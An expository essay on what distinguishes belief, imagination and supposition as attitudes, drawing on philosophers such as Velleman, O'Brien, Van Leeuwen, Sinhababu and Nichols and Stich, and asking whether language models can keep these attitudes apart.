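# What Makes Belief, Imagination and Supposition Different Attitudes, and Whether Language Models Can Have Them

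## Contents, formats and attitudes

A propositional attitude is a mental state about a proposition, and a proposition is what a that-clause expresses. Believing, imagining and supposing that it is raining are three such attitudes. Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes one of these states a belief and another a mere supposition when both are about the same proposition. The question now also arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model receives news reports, novels, hypotheses and lies alike as text, and converts all of them into the same kind of numbers. Experiments can partly answer whether it can distinguish what it takes to be true from what is only supposed, pretended or attributed to somebody in a text, but the answer also depends on what one means by belief.

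Suppose Ana believes that it is raining, and Ben imagines that it is raining. Carla, who is planning an outdoor fire drill, supposes that it is raining so that she can work out where everyone would stand. All three states have the same content, the proposition that it is raining, which is true if rain is falling and false otherwise. A German speaker who thinks *es regnet* has a thought with the same content. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form of an attitude report as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. The reports about Ana, Ben and Carla contain the same proposition but different attitudes.

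Myers, in *Imaginative Beliefs*, adds another component, format, which is how a state encodes its content. A photograph of a wet street and a sentence about it can carry some of the same information in different formats. Mental states can also differ in format. A belief that it is warm might use a discrete concept, WARM, or a physical quantity that rises with the temperature, as the column in a thermometer does. On Myers's account, content, format and attitude vary independently. Ana could believe that it is snowing (new content, same attitude), or want it to rain (same content, new attitude). Most important here, her belief and Carla's supposition can have the same content and the same sentence-like format, and then they differ only in attitude.

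The word "imagine" can obscure the distinction between attitude and format, because people use it for both. *Imagination* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the two uses with a fire at King's College. One person pictures the college in flames while taking the fire to be fictional. Another sees a news alert, pictures the same flames, and believes the college is burning. Both have a mental image, but only the first is imagining in the sense that contrasts with believing. It may also be possible to have the attitude without the image. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen gives the example of a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* who imagines that elves can live forever, which nobody could picture because it would take too long. Some philosophers still hold that all imagining needs imagery. The attitude that belongs with belief and supposition is propositional imagination,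 which is imagining that something is the case, with or without a mental image.

Supposition is taking a proposition as a premise for reasoning without believing it. For example, someone might suppose that a certain candidate wins the election and think through what would happen to the economy. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a kind of imagining. Those who separate the two point out that imagining tends to be more detailed and to stir emotions, while a supposition can be as bare as a line in a proof. Either way, Ben and Carla, unlike Ana, haven't taken a stand on the weather, so if the sky turns out to be clear, only Ana was wrong.

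### Functional role and the belief box

The most common account of what distinguishes one attitude from another is functional role, meaning a state's typical causes and its effects on other states and on behaviour. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into input, output and internal conditions. Ana's belief that it is raining typically comes from evidence, such as drops on her face, and leads her to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it were raining. She also uses the belief as a premise when she reasons about anything the weather affects. For example, if she believes that rain cancels the football match, she will conclude that the match is off.

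Carla's supposition, by contrast, comes from a decision and needs no evidence. She can still use it as a premise, and if she knows about the match, she too can infer that it would be off. But her conclusion holds only under the supposition, and she does not ring the team. The same is largely true of Ben, though he may also shiver a little. The three colleagues therefore seem to make similar inferences, and their states differ more clearly in what starts them and what they lead to.

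Those differences are hard to infer from behaviour, because what a person does depends on several attitudes at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out, a person who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks the umbrella will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard name for this dependence of each attitude on the others, the holism of the mental. If Ana takes an umbrella and Ben does not, the reason may be that she believes it will rain and he only imagines it, or that Ben likes getting wet.

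Philosophers often describe these roles with a metaphor of boxes. They say that to believe it is raining is to have a mental representation with that content in one's "belief box", and to want it to rain is to have one in the "desire box". The metaphor rests on a formula from Jerry Fodor, who did most to develop this way of thinking. On his formula, an organism has a given attitude to the proposition P if and only if it stands in a certain functional relation to a mental representation that means P. Each box is a label for one such relation, so changing the relation changes the attitude even if the representation stays the same.

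In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich add a further box to their diagrams for what a person pretends or considers hypothetically. A box records that certain states share a cluster of causal properties. Nichols and Stich warn that it implies nothing about where in the brain those states are, so its contents could be scattered across the cortex. In *The pretense debate*, Stich and Tarzia (2015) note that the psychologist Alan Leslie puts pretend representations in quotation marks where Nichols and Stich draw a separate box, and they treat the two notations as equivalent. So a mind could store a belief and a supposition side by side, with a mark on one of them, and the two-box picture would still be accurate as long as the mark changed what that representation caused.

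This leaves open whether a description of an attitude's role must cover internal workings as well as behaviour. The Stanford entry on belief illustrates the question with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves like a normal human, but nobody knows what is inside him. Some philosophers say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, because they think only his pattern of actual and potential behaviour matters. Others hold that he believes it only if he has the right sort of internal representation.

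A parallel choice arises over what distinguishes one attitude from another, which is the first of the two questions that run through this subject. A state might be a belief rather than an imagining because of the effects it has, given what the person desires, or because of the mechanism that produces and processes it. Functionalists disagree about which. The answer determines whether a language model's behaviour could ever be enough to show which attitude it has, or whether someone would have to examine its internal workings.

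### How a language model represents a text

Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how these models work. A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for every possible next token. After "To be or not to", the most probable token is likely to be "be". To generate a longer passage, the system repeatedly adds a probable token to the sequence and runs the computation again.

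The model first assigns each token a list of numbers, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Many layers then revise the list in turn before the model makes its prediction, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from other tokens. For example, the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" come to carry information about the class. The numbers that the model computes at each token and each layer are its activations. This design implies that the activations for "raining" after "let us suppose that it is" will differ from those after "I looked outside and it is", but it does not settle whether the difference amounts to anything like a difference of attitude.

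A model has two sources of information, and it matters which one a test draws on. The first is training. Developers gradually adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting text from an enormous collection. They then train it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked, which turns a program that continues text into a chatbot. What the model learns in training, such as that rain makes streets wet, is stored in the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. The second source is the prompt, the text a user supplies. The model can only learn from the prompt that it is dry in Oslo this morning. To answer whether the streets of Oslo are wet, it needs information from both sources, which it combines in its activations.

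Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, but Millière and Buckner caution against inferring that this is all the model does. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. Researchers often use two tools to find out what a trained model does internally. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information off the model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In an intervention, researchers change part of the activations to see how the output changes. If erasing the information about number makes the model produce "the keys is", the model had been relying on that information. Probes alone cannot show such reliance, because activations can contain information that does not affect the answer.

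The second question is whether one format can carry both what a text asserts and what it only supposes. Format and attitude vary independently, so two states can share a format and differ in attitude, as Ana's belief and Carla's supposition may. Everything inside a language model has the same format, patterns of activation, but it doesn't follow that nothing in the model separates a belief from a hypothesis. People might well be in the same position. Nichols and Stich propose that human beliefs and pretence representations are in a single code. If they are right, people use one format for both and can still tell a banana from a telephone after a game in which one stood for the other.

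The parallel does not show that models succeed, though. A mind with one code needs something else, such as a box or a mark, to separate the attitudes, and it has to affect what happens next. For example, we might tell a model that it is dry in Oslo, then ask it to suppose that it is raining there. If we ask whether the streets would be wet, it should say yes. If we ask whether someone who is leaving home in Oslo right now needs an umbrella, it should say no. If it says yes to the second question, it has treated the supposition as a fact. Keeping what one imagines or supposes from being added to what one believes is usually called quarantine. Human quarantine sometimes fails too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imagination, a person who has just imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate before opening the door. An occasional failure would therefore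 not show that a model lacks the distinction altogether. Nor would one pair of right answers show that it has the distinction, since the wording of the questions might be enough to prompt them.

### Whose attitude?

Language models raise another source of confusion, which hardly arises with Ana and her colleagues. Imagine this prompt: "It is dry in Oslo. Ana, who has been indoors all day, believes that it is raining. Answer as Captain Holm, an old sailor who is convinced that it is snowing." The example involves three views of the weather. Ana's belief that it is raining is an attributed belief, one that the text assigns to somebody. Holm, the character the model plays, believes that it is snowing. The model itself takes it to be dry, if it takes anything to be the case. An answer predicting that Ana will pick up her umbrella is evidence about how well the model handles attributed beliefs,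 while an answer telling the reader to wrap up against the snow is evidence about Holm.

Having an attitude and attributing one are different abilities. Stich and Tarzia cite a New Caledonian crow that bent a piece of wire and used it to pull food out of a narrow pipe. The crow plausibly wanted the food, but nothing in the episode suggests that it had the concept of wanting or thought of other crows as wanting things. The concern about language models is the reverse, that they might attribute attitudes without having any. Even if a model is very good at working out what Ana will do, that doesn't show whether it has beliefs of its own. If it does have beliefs, it can believe "Ana believes that it is raining" without believing "it is raining", although the first sentence contains the second.

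In people, attributing and imagining may also share some mechanisms. Simulation theorists hold that we understand other people by recreating their states of mind in imagination. Their opponents hold that we apply an unspoken theory of how people work, and many recent accounts combine the two. If simulation plays any part, a person may predict Ana's behaviour by briefly imagining that it is raining. It would be a mistake to assume that a language model does the same, or to rule it out.

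Separating the model from the character is harder. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that the behaviour of chatbots is best understood as role-play. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account that extends this idea. On this account, the first stage of training teaches a model many characters, and the later stage selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", which has its own goals, beliefs and values. If that is right, telling the model to stop being Captain Holm brings back the Assistant, and "it is dry in Oslo" is then another character's view rather than the model's own. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it, a distinction it credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. A model that had realised Holm would take it to be snowing, whereas one that only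 played him would produce lines about snow as an actor would.

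## What belief and imagination do when desires are the same

Suppose Ana and Ben both want to stay dry. Ana believes that it is raining and takes an umbrella, while Ben only imagines that it is raining and doesn't take one. On the motivational view of belief, to believe a proposition p is just to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p were true. Taking an umbrella would satisfy Ana's desire to stay dry if it were raining, so taking it shows that she believes it is raining, even if the sky turns out to be clear.

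David Velleman gave the best-known statement of this definition in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), mainly to reject it. In *Imagination and the motivational view of belief* (2005), O'Brien amended the definition before replying to him, because states other than belief can also lead to such behaviour. If Ana sees rain through the window, her perception disposes her to take an umbrella, but only by making her believe it is raining. O'Brien therefore requires that the attitude have this effect by itself, and relative to a fixed set of desires.

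The background matters because of the holism of the mental, meaning that what a belief leads someone to do depends on their other mental states. In *Imagination in Thought and Action*, Ichino (2015) gives the example of her own belief that she is a PhD student. She writes "PhD student" on her CV because she wants the CV to be truthful. If she wanted to fake it, she might write "Emeritus Professor" instead.

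### Holding desires fixed

We can write this dependence as a function. Let E(A, p, D, B) stand for the effects of having attitude A to the proposition p, for someone with desires D and background beliefs B. The effects may include actions, inferences and emotions. Believing and imagining have the same role only if

E(believing, p, D, B) = E(imagining, p, D, B) for every p, D and B.

A fixed-desire comparison tests one instance of this equation by comparing what two states with the same content do while the person's desires stay the same. This assumes that the subject has desires, which is disputed for language models. Background beliefs should also stay the same as far as possible, but they can't always match completely. Ben may well believe that it is dry while he imagines rain, but Ana, who believes that it is raining, can't easily also believe that it is dry.

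Suppose Ana and Ben are about to leave a windowless office. Both know that an umbrella keeps rain off and that drumming on a desk sounds like a downpour. Apart from Ana's belief, neither has any reason to expect rain. The table shows what each would probably do, given three different desires.

| What the person wants | Believes that it is raining | Imagines that it is raining |
|---|---|---|
| To stay dry | Takes an umbrella | Leaves the umbrella behind |
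| To act out a storm | Drums on the desk and howls | Drums on the desk and howls |
| Nothing that rain affects | Goes home as usual | Goes home as usual |

An observer who saw Ana and Ben only when they wanted to act out a storm, or when they wanted nothing that rain affects, might conclude that believing and imagining have the same role. The two attitudes lead to different behavior only when Ana and Ben want to stay dry. However many desires lead them to act alike, an untried one might still lead them to act differently, and a single difference is enough to show that the roles are not the same.

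A comparison of belief and imagination should also hold desires fixed. If Ana wants to stay dry and Ben wants to act out a storm, they will behave differently even if both believe that it is raining.

### Velleman's elephant

Velleman objects to the motivational view because he thinks imagining motivates people as belief does. His main example is a child who pretends to be an elephant. The child imagines weighing a ton and having floppy ears, and waits to see what he feels disposed to do. He treats a chair as a pail of water and his arm as a trunk, which he lowers to the chair. This would get him a drink if what he imagines were true, so his imagining seems to meet the view's definition of belief, even though he doesn't believe he is an elephant.

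Velleman also borrows David Hume's case of a man hanging at a great height in a metal cage. The man knows the cage is secure, yet he imagines falling, and he may cling to the bars although he knows this makes him no safer. In *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), Shah and Velleman make the same claim about assuming and supposing. Velleman argues that if behaviour cannot distinguish belief from these other attitudes, the difference must lie in what produces and regulates them. The mechanisms behind belief, unlike those behind imagining, have the function of getting things right.

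O'Brien replies that the child needs more than his imagining. The child could daydream about being an elephant on the plains of Africa without moving. To pretend, he must also want to act out what he imagines, and he needs beliefs about the room he is in. He has to know that he has an arm and that a chair is within reach, and he has to treat the arm as the trunk. Sinhababu reports in *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination* (2013) that Paul Noordhof made similar comments in 2001. Sinhababu considers this kind of reply decisive. On his account, the imaginings combine with beliefs to produce a belief about which action will serve the pretender's ends, and that belief motivates the action.

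O'Brien expects Velleman to answer that she has picked the wrong imagining, and that the child is moved by one that already connects the game to the room, in which he imagines of this very arm that it is a trunk. She objects that if she came to believe that she, Lucy O'Brien, was an elephant, she would buy a new bed and look for a way to resign from her job. When she imagines it, she feels no urge to do either. She also doubts that the child regards it as true that his arm is a trunk, because nothing could be both an arm and a trunk. His state seems more like seeing a cloud as a camel. Even this imagining, she argues, leads to action only because he believes that he has an arm and that the chair is there.

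The point about needing other beliefs is weaker than it looks, because Ana's belief that it is raining doesn't lead to anything either unless she also believes that umbrellas keep rain off. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more carefully that what makes sense of an action is a means-end belief, a belief that doing one thing will bring about another. Imagining that a ruler is a sword doesn't explain why a child swings it unless he also believes that swinging it will count as stabbing the monster. But "it is raining" isn't a means-end belief, so Ana needs one too. O'Brien's example of the new bed is the better argument, because the same person with the same desires behaves differently when believing something than when imagining it.

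She also explains why Velleman's claim was attractive. His argument needs one sense of "behaving as if p were true" that covers both Ana and Ben, but the phrase can mean two things. It can mean behaving as one does when one takes p to be actually true, as Ana does with her umbrella. It can also mean behaving merely as if p were true, without taking it to be, as Ben does when he drums on the desk.

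Van Leeuwen's reply in *The Motivational Role of Belief* also centres on an ambiguity, but this one is in the phrase "motivational role". The phrase can refer to a very general pattern, in which an attitude causes behaviour that would satisfy one's desires if its content were true. Van Leeuwen grants that imagining sometimes fits this pattern. But the phrase can also refer to all of an attitude's characteristic effects on behaviour. Velleman needs this second sense, because belief and imagination could share the general pattern and still lead people to do different things.

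Van Leeuwen uses an example to show that belief and imagination affect behaviour differently even when desires are the same. A young man called Josh gets a letter saying that his uncle has left him one of two houses. One is on the beach, and the other is inland in an area full of rats. Whichever house Josh gets, he imagines in detail having got the other. He looks for deals on grills and surfboards if he gets the beach house, and for an exterminator if he gets the inland one. In each case he imagines what he believes in the other, and his desires are the same in both. The difference in his behaviour must therefore come from which house he believes he has and which he only imagines having.

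On Van Leeuwen's account, imaginings can guide action directly, but beliefs determine when they do. He remembers playing with his friend Chris in a muddy field, pretending to be heroes fighting monsters with sticks for swords. Chris called out that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magical powers. When Chris said that he was really stuck, Van Leeuwen forgot about the monsters and went to pull Chris's boot out of the mud. His beliefs about the field had been available all along, and he stopped pretending when he came to believe that the trouble was no longer part of the game. He went back to playing only when he believed that Chris was free, and imagining it wouldn't have been enough. For this reason, Van Leeuwen calls belief the practical ground of imagining.

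Ichino still sides with Velleman. She points out that a person can have a disposition without acting on it. Someone who believes she should work on her thesis, and wants to, may write nothing all day because her computer is broken. Ichino thinks imagining p gives people the same disposition as believing p, but that something blocks it more often. She thinks an important obstacle is the person's awareness that she is only imagining. So Josh may ignore the surfboards he imagines because he knows he is imagining them. The same would apply to Ben and the umbrella. Ben believes he is only imagining rain, while Ana has no such belief about herself, so the background beliefs in the table were not quite the same.

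A cleaner comparison would need people who mistake their imaginings for beliefs. Ichino suggests that some religious convictions are imaginings of this kind, and that superstitions are also imaginings that move people to act. She classifies them as imaginings because they respond poorly to evidence and fit badly with the person's other beliefs. An opponent can reply that they are just bad beliefs. Van Leeuwen has argued in later work that many religious people do not genuinely believe what they profess. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* makes the related objection that in many such cases an unusual content explains the unusual behaviour, so there is no need for a different attitude. This is a reason to keep the content fixed as well as the desires. Superstitions make poor test cases because few people hold an ordinary, well-supported belief with the same content.

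The 2026 conference paper objects that Ichino's account still relies on belief. If a belief about the imagining determines whether it leads to action, the imagining doesn't motivate action in the way a belief would. The paper proposes that a feeling of certainty can determine this instead. A child who has often seen people pretend to be elephants may feel that lifting his arm is the right move, and his playmates' reactions can strengthen the feeling. This proposal avoids an explicit belief about what counts as a trunk, but a strong feeling that a movement will succeed is hard to tell apart from a belief that it will when the feeling also guides the movement.

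### Inference and perception

Belief and imagination differ in more than their effects on action. In *Imagination and Belief*, Sinhababu lists three functional properties of belief that imagination seems to lack, concerning inference, perception and the choice of means to ends.

Beliefs combine with other beliefs to produce new ones, and imaginings combine with other imaginings in a similar way, but the two don't mix freely. In Sinhababu's 2013 paper, someone imagines that his house is on fire and that he is a superhero whom fire cannot hurt. He believes that the house is fine and that fire would hurt him. Together, the imagined fire and the believed vulnerability imply that he is in danger, but he doesn't draw that conclusion, either as a belief or within the daydream. He can also imagine that he is Spider-Man while believing that he isn't, without the strain of believing a contradiction.

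This separation isn't complete, since Carla can use her beliefs about football when she reasons from her supposition. Sinhababu allows that the rules of a game or story sometimes let people fill in an imagined scene with what they believe, and supposing for the sake of planning seems to have a similar rule. But the influence is mostly from belief to imagination.

Perception affects belief and imagination differently. A person who sees that p, and attends to it, normally comes to believe that p. Someone reading *Macbeth* sees words on a page and believes that there is a book in front of him, but he imagines three witches around a cauldron. To believe in the witches, he would need some reason to distrust his senses. People can also imagine things at will. Sinhababu can imagine a man juggling pineapples in front of him whenever he likes, but to believe it he would have to hire a juggler. The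 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* similarly notes that we can form and revise imaginings whether or not we take them to be true. Velleman and Ichino rely on this difference to distinguish the attitudes.

They disagree with Sinhababu about the choice of means to ends. If a person wants something and believes that an action would make it more likely, she has some motivation to do it. Merely imagining that the action would help rarely motivates her. Daydreaming about being Spider-Man doesn't usually lead people to try to shoot webs from their wrists. Even in games that involve action, the effect is limited, since children who make mud pies don't usually eat them. His 2013 paper adds that people sincerely assert what they believe and not what they imagine. If someone at a party asks whether he and a friend are dating, he may briefly picture it, but he will say no. He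 thinks this may not be a separate property, because asserting is an action.

Comparing belief and imagination while holding desires fixed reveals only some of the differences between them. It shows which actions follow from believing something and from imagining it, and it can show which conclusions a person draws. Because the comparison starts with both states already in place, it leaves out how they arose, such as the belief from perception and the imagining from a whim.

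### The norm of truth

Some philosophers think that the difference lies instead in a standard the person applies. If Ana believes that it is raining and it isn't, she has made a mistake, while Ben, who only imagines it, has not. In 1967 John Urmson argued that the difference between remembering a trial and imagining one depends on what would count as success. A person is remembering if he intends his account to match what happened, and imagining if he aims only for something like interest or plausibility. Lloyd Humberstone argued in 1992 that an attitude cannot be a belief unless the person has a background intention that it succeed only if it is true. According to Shah and Velleman, thinking of an attitude as a belief involves applying the norm that it is correct if and only if it is true.

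Sinhababu agrees that beliefs ought to be true, but he denies that people must apply this norm to a state for it to be a belief, or that applying it turns an imagining into a belief. In one of his examples, a man thinks it unjust to imagine that someone loves him when she doesn't. He applies a norm of truth to his fantasies, but one day he gets carried away and imagines that she loves him anyway. If applying the norm were enough for belief, he would now believe that she loves him. In fact he believes that she doesn't, which is why he feels guilty. In another example, Vera has vowed never to assume anything false. She breaks the vow when she assumes a position to try to refute it by deriving a contradiction, but she never believes the position.

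Sinhababu argues that people can have beliefs without applying a norm of truth, and he gives two examples. Priscilla is convinced that people should represent the world in whatever way is most useful, whether or not it is accurate. She still has beliefs, though she would have none if belief required applying a norm of truth. Oliver adopted a norm of optimism after reading that positive thinking reduces the risk of cancer, but he still has beliefs, including depressing ones.

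Priscilla and Oliver go on responding to evidence, but Sinhababu argues that this doesn't show they still tacitly accept the norm of truth. By the same reasoning, he says, anyone prone to wishful thinking would tacitly accept a norm that permits it. It would not help to say that believing requires following the norm successfully, since a false belief would then not be a belief.

These examples threaten some versions of the view more than others. Only Urmson claims outright that applying the norm is enough, so the runaway fantasy is mainly a problem for him. Priscilla is a problem for both Urmson and Humberstone. Shah and Velleman have a possible reply, because strictly speaking they require whoever classifies the attitude to apply the norm, and an observer could hold Priscilla's opinions to a standard of truth that she rejects. Sinhababu points out that they also want observers to defer to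 the subject about which attitude she has, and he takes this to make her own norms decisive. If he is misreading them, their view can perhaps accommodate Priscilla, but it would then concern when we should call a state a belief, and would explain little about why she takes an umbrella when she thinks it is raining.

### Disasters that amuse

Emotions raise a problem for the idea that belief and imagination work alike. *Just the imagination* (Nichols 2006) discusses theories on which mental mechanisms process an imagining and a belief with the same content in much the same way, including the single-code theory Nichols developed with Stich. If so, an imagined disaster should have roughly the same emotional effects as a believed one. Sometimes it does, as with the man in Hume's cage. But people watching *Dr. Strangelove* may be amused when Slim Pickens rides a nuclear bomb to his death, although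 they are imagining the end of the world. Sinhababu discusses this example and stresses that the emotions differ in kind as well as degree. Viewers who enjoy the film don't feel a weaker version of the horror they would feel if they believed that billions were about to die.

Nichols suggests that differences between our desires about real and imaginary situations can explain such cases. A viewer may want the film to end in catastrophe because that suits a black comedy, without wanting a real catastrophe. Sinhababu adds that a taste for black comedy leads people to think about the scene without focusing on its horrific features. If this is right, the laughing viewer and a horrified believer differ in their desires as well as their attitudes, just as Ben and Ana do when he wants to act out a storm and she wants to stay dry.

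The rival explanation is that the attitude itself makes the difference, so the same desire leads to horror when it combines with a belief and to amusement when it combines with an imagining. To decide between the two explanations, we would need people whose relevant desires about fiction and reality match. One example is a viewer who dislikes black comedy and wants nobody to die, in films or in life. Nichols's explanation predicts that the bomb will upset her, though perhaps less than a real one would. If she finds it funny anyway, desires don't explain the difference. Another example is a member of a doomsday sect who wants the real world to end. Nichols's explanation implies that she may well be pleased to learn that it is about to end.

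The case is harder if someone tells the laughing viewers halfway through that the explosion on the screen is real. They would presumably stop laughing. Their general desires, to be amused and for people not to die, would be the same as before, so this looks like an effect of the attitude. Nichols could answer that the news made a different desire relevant, since a wish that real people should live has no bearing on a film. That seems right, but then which desires are relevant depends on whether the person believes or imagines the disaster.

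The two explanations are therefore compatible, and the result of the comparison depends on which desires we hold fixed. If we fix all the viewers' desires, believing and imagining produce different emotions, so they differ in role. But the emotions may be the same if we fix only the desires at work at a given moment. A single mechanism could then combine viewers' desires with the disaster they believe in or imagine to produce feelings.

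### What moves a pretender

The main question about pretence is also which desires motivate it. Nichols and Stich hold that a pretender acts on a real desire. Someone who imagines being a thief comes to believe that if he were a thief, he would point a gun at a bank teller. He also wants to behave similarly to how he would if he were one. This belief and desire lead him to point a finger and shout. On this account, imagining affects his behaviour only by giving him the conditional belief.

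Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft think an imagined counterpart of desire can motivate action. Doggett and Egan (2007), in *Wanting Things You Don't Want*, call this state an i-desire and argue that it is needed in addition to belief, desire and imagination. In their example, you are pretending to be a bank robber and feel moved to point your finger at the person playing the teller. You don't believe you are a robber, and you don't want to rob anyone. But you might have an i-desire for the money, and this i-desire would combine with what you imagine much as a real robber's desire combines with his beliefs. I-desires could also explain some emotions about fiction. Someone watching *Romeo and Juliet* may in some sense want Juliet to live, although he would be annoyed if the theatre changed the ending.

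Van Leeuwen (2011), in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, rejects both accounts. He once saw two improvisers in a duel scene pretend to mount pterodactyls and start jousting. Neither of them can have believed that if he were in a duel, he would mount a pterodactyl. Conditional beliefs also have trouble explaining choice, because a person who pretends to be a doctor can choose whether to perform an operation or refuse to, but she can't choose what to believe a doctor would do. If an adult pretends to be a child pretending to be a dinosaur, it is hard even to state the conditional belief that is supposed to motivate him.

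The cases of the pterodactyls and the doctor count against the conditional belief more than against the real desire. An improviser could believe that in this scene he is now riding a pterodactyl, and want to move accordingly. He would then choose what to do next by deciding what happens in the scene, which requires no new belief about duels. Peter Langland-Hassan gives an account of this kind. As Sinhababu describes it, people who play at a teddy bears' tea party believe that the game requires them to act as if the bears like tea, and they want to do what it requires. They don't also have to imagine that the bears like tea. Sinhababu objects that this doesn't explain daydreams or fiction, in which people imagine a lot without doing much. That is a good reason to keep imagination as a separate attitude, but it doesn't undermine the account of what motivates people in games.

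Van Leeuwen discusses two cases that are hard to explain with i-desires. In a scene from *Rebel Without a Cause*, James Dean plays a teenager who is pretending to be a married man looking at a house. One set of imagined beliefs and desires could explain why Dean acts like the teenager, but it would become incoherent if it also had to include the husband's. In the other case, two friends at a swimming pool hold up fingers to score other people's dives, half judging and half pretending to be judges. It is unclear how a theory with one system for serious action and another for pretence could describe what they are doing. Kind (2011) argues in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Desire* that i-desires are an unnecessary addition to the mind and fail to explain what people are doing when they pretend or engage with fiction.

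O'Brien's daydreaming child perhaps raises a more basic difficulty. He may imagine wanting water and imagine that lowering his trunk will get it, yet sit still because he has no real desire to act out the scene. Once he has that desire, an i-desire isn't needed to explain why he moves, though it might still help explain which movements he makes and how he feels while making them. Van Leeuwen's alternative, on which mental imagery blends with perception and guides pretence directly, faces a similar question because, as the 2026 paper points out, a person can daydream about being in Spain without doing anything about it.

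The dispute affects how to read the case in which Ana and Ben both want to act out a storm. If real desires move pretenders, Ana and Ben both drum on the desk because they want to act out a storm and know what one sounds like. Ana's belief that it is actually raining then contributes nothing, so their matching behaviour is not evidence that believing and imagining motivate people in the same way. If i-desires move pretenders, the comparison is fair only if Ana and Ben have the same i-desires too.

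## Studies of pretence and the theory of a single code

Pretenders have to keep track of a situation that they know isn't real. Most theories of how they do this start from a pretend tea party that Alan Leslie held with two-year-olds. The child pretends to fill two toy cups from a bottle and decides whether it contains juice or tea. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back beside the other, then asks the child to point to the full cup and to the empty one. Both cups are actually empty throughout. According to Langland-Hassan, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, all ten two-year-olds pointed to the cup that had been turned upside down as the empty one and to the other as the full one.

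The children can't have answered by looking at the cups, because both were actually empty. They are also unlikely to have guessed, since the chance of all ten picking the right cup at random would have been 1 in 1,024. They must have combined what had happened in the game with something they knew about upturned cups. But the result fits several accounts of what was going on in their minds. A child might have represented the other cup as full of tea, or might only have thought that it would be full if the tea were real. A child who had merely learned to call a cup "empty" once somebody upends it would also pass. The task also doesn't show what a child believes about the cups after the game, because it stops when she points.

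Nichols and Stich wanted examples from adults as well, but found few in the literature. They gave ten college students written instructions to act out scenes, alone or in pairs, in a room with a banana, a telephone and some office supplies. The scenes included being a train, being a dead cat, hearing a suspicious noise in the basement at night, and eating in a fancy restaurant. Nichols and Stich filmed the students and interviewed them afterwards.

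Much of what the students did was orderly. A "cashier" who had charged $4.85 and received $20 in play money gave $15.15 in change. A student who heard the burglar dialled the emergency number by touching the buttons without pressing them. But the students also made things up. One diner claimed an allergy to pepper that she didn't have. Another asked for a sharper knife, and his waiter brought a two-handed Japanese sword and later beheaded the diner's companion with it. When Nichols and Stich asked whether it had ever seemed to them that they were really in a restaurant, they all said no.

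The study had no comparison group, and Nichols and Stich acknowledge that the data don't allow statistical analysis. Eight of the ten students also answered the interview questions with their partner in the room, which may have made them reluctant to admit confusion. The examples are still useful as a list of things that a theory of pretence has to explain, including both the correct change and the sword.

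The third study concerns what children think pretending is. In 1993 the psychologist Angeline Lillard showed children a toy troll called Moe hopping up and down, and told them that he came from a land without kangaroos and didn't know what a kangaroo was. When she asked whether Moe was pretending to be a kangaroo, most of the four-year-olds said that he was, and Stich and Tarzia report the same answer from five-year-olds. An adult would probably say that Moe can't pretend to be something he has never heard of. Most of these children had passed a standard test of understanding that people can have false beliefs, so Langland-Hassan takes the result to show that they thought of pretending as acting like the thing, whatever the pretender has in mind.

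The children's answers about Moe reveal little about how they themselves pretend, because a child can pretend to be a kangaroo without knowing what makes this pretending. The children may also have understood "pretending to be a kangaroo" to mean hopping like one, in which case they answered correctly.

### The tea party in the Possible World Box

Nichols and Stich add an extra box to their model of the mind for pretence and hypotheses, the Possible World Box. It holds representations of what the world would be like given some assumption, which the person need not believe or want to be true. In the game described next, "green" refers to the cup that the experimenter upends and "blue" to the other one.

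Pretence begins when the child accepts an initial premise, and a representation with the content "we are going to have a tea party" enters her Possible World Box. She could also refuse the premise, as Abe does in a recorded conversation between two four-year-olds. Val suggests pretending that a monster is coming, and Abe won't because it is too scary.

Not much follows from the premise alone. To work out what happens to tea in an upturned cup, the child needs her ordinary knowledge of cups and liquids, so Nichols and Stich suppose that the contents of her Belief Box also go into the Possible World Box. But these include her belief that the cups are empty, which contradicts the pretence that she has just filled them. Some mechanism must remove the beliefs that conflict with the pretence and leave the rest.

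Nichols and Stich assign this job to a mechanism they call the UpDater, which people also need when they learn something new. For example, Nichols believes that his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her, until he hears the bear hit the floor and giggling coming from her room. He then has to change some of his beliefs about the baby and the bear while keeping his other beliefs about the house. In the tea party, the UpDater treats the pretence premise like new information, removing "the cups are empty" and keeping "liquid runs out of an upturned cup".

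The child can now reason within the game. When the experimenter upends the green cup, a representation of this event goes into the box, and the same inference mechanisms that form her real beliefs derive that the green cup is empty and the blue one still full. Inference doesn't settle other details, such as whether there is cake or who else is coming. The child's knowledge of how tea parties usually go narrows the options, and a further mechanism, the Script Elaborator, fills in the rest. It must also be able to depart from the usual course of events, since one of the students ground pepper with the heel of his shoe.

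To answer the experimenter, the child needs a belief about the pretend tea party. According to the theory, she comes to believe that if the party were real, the green cup would be empty, and she points to it because she wants to play along.

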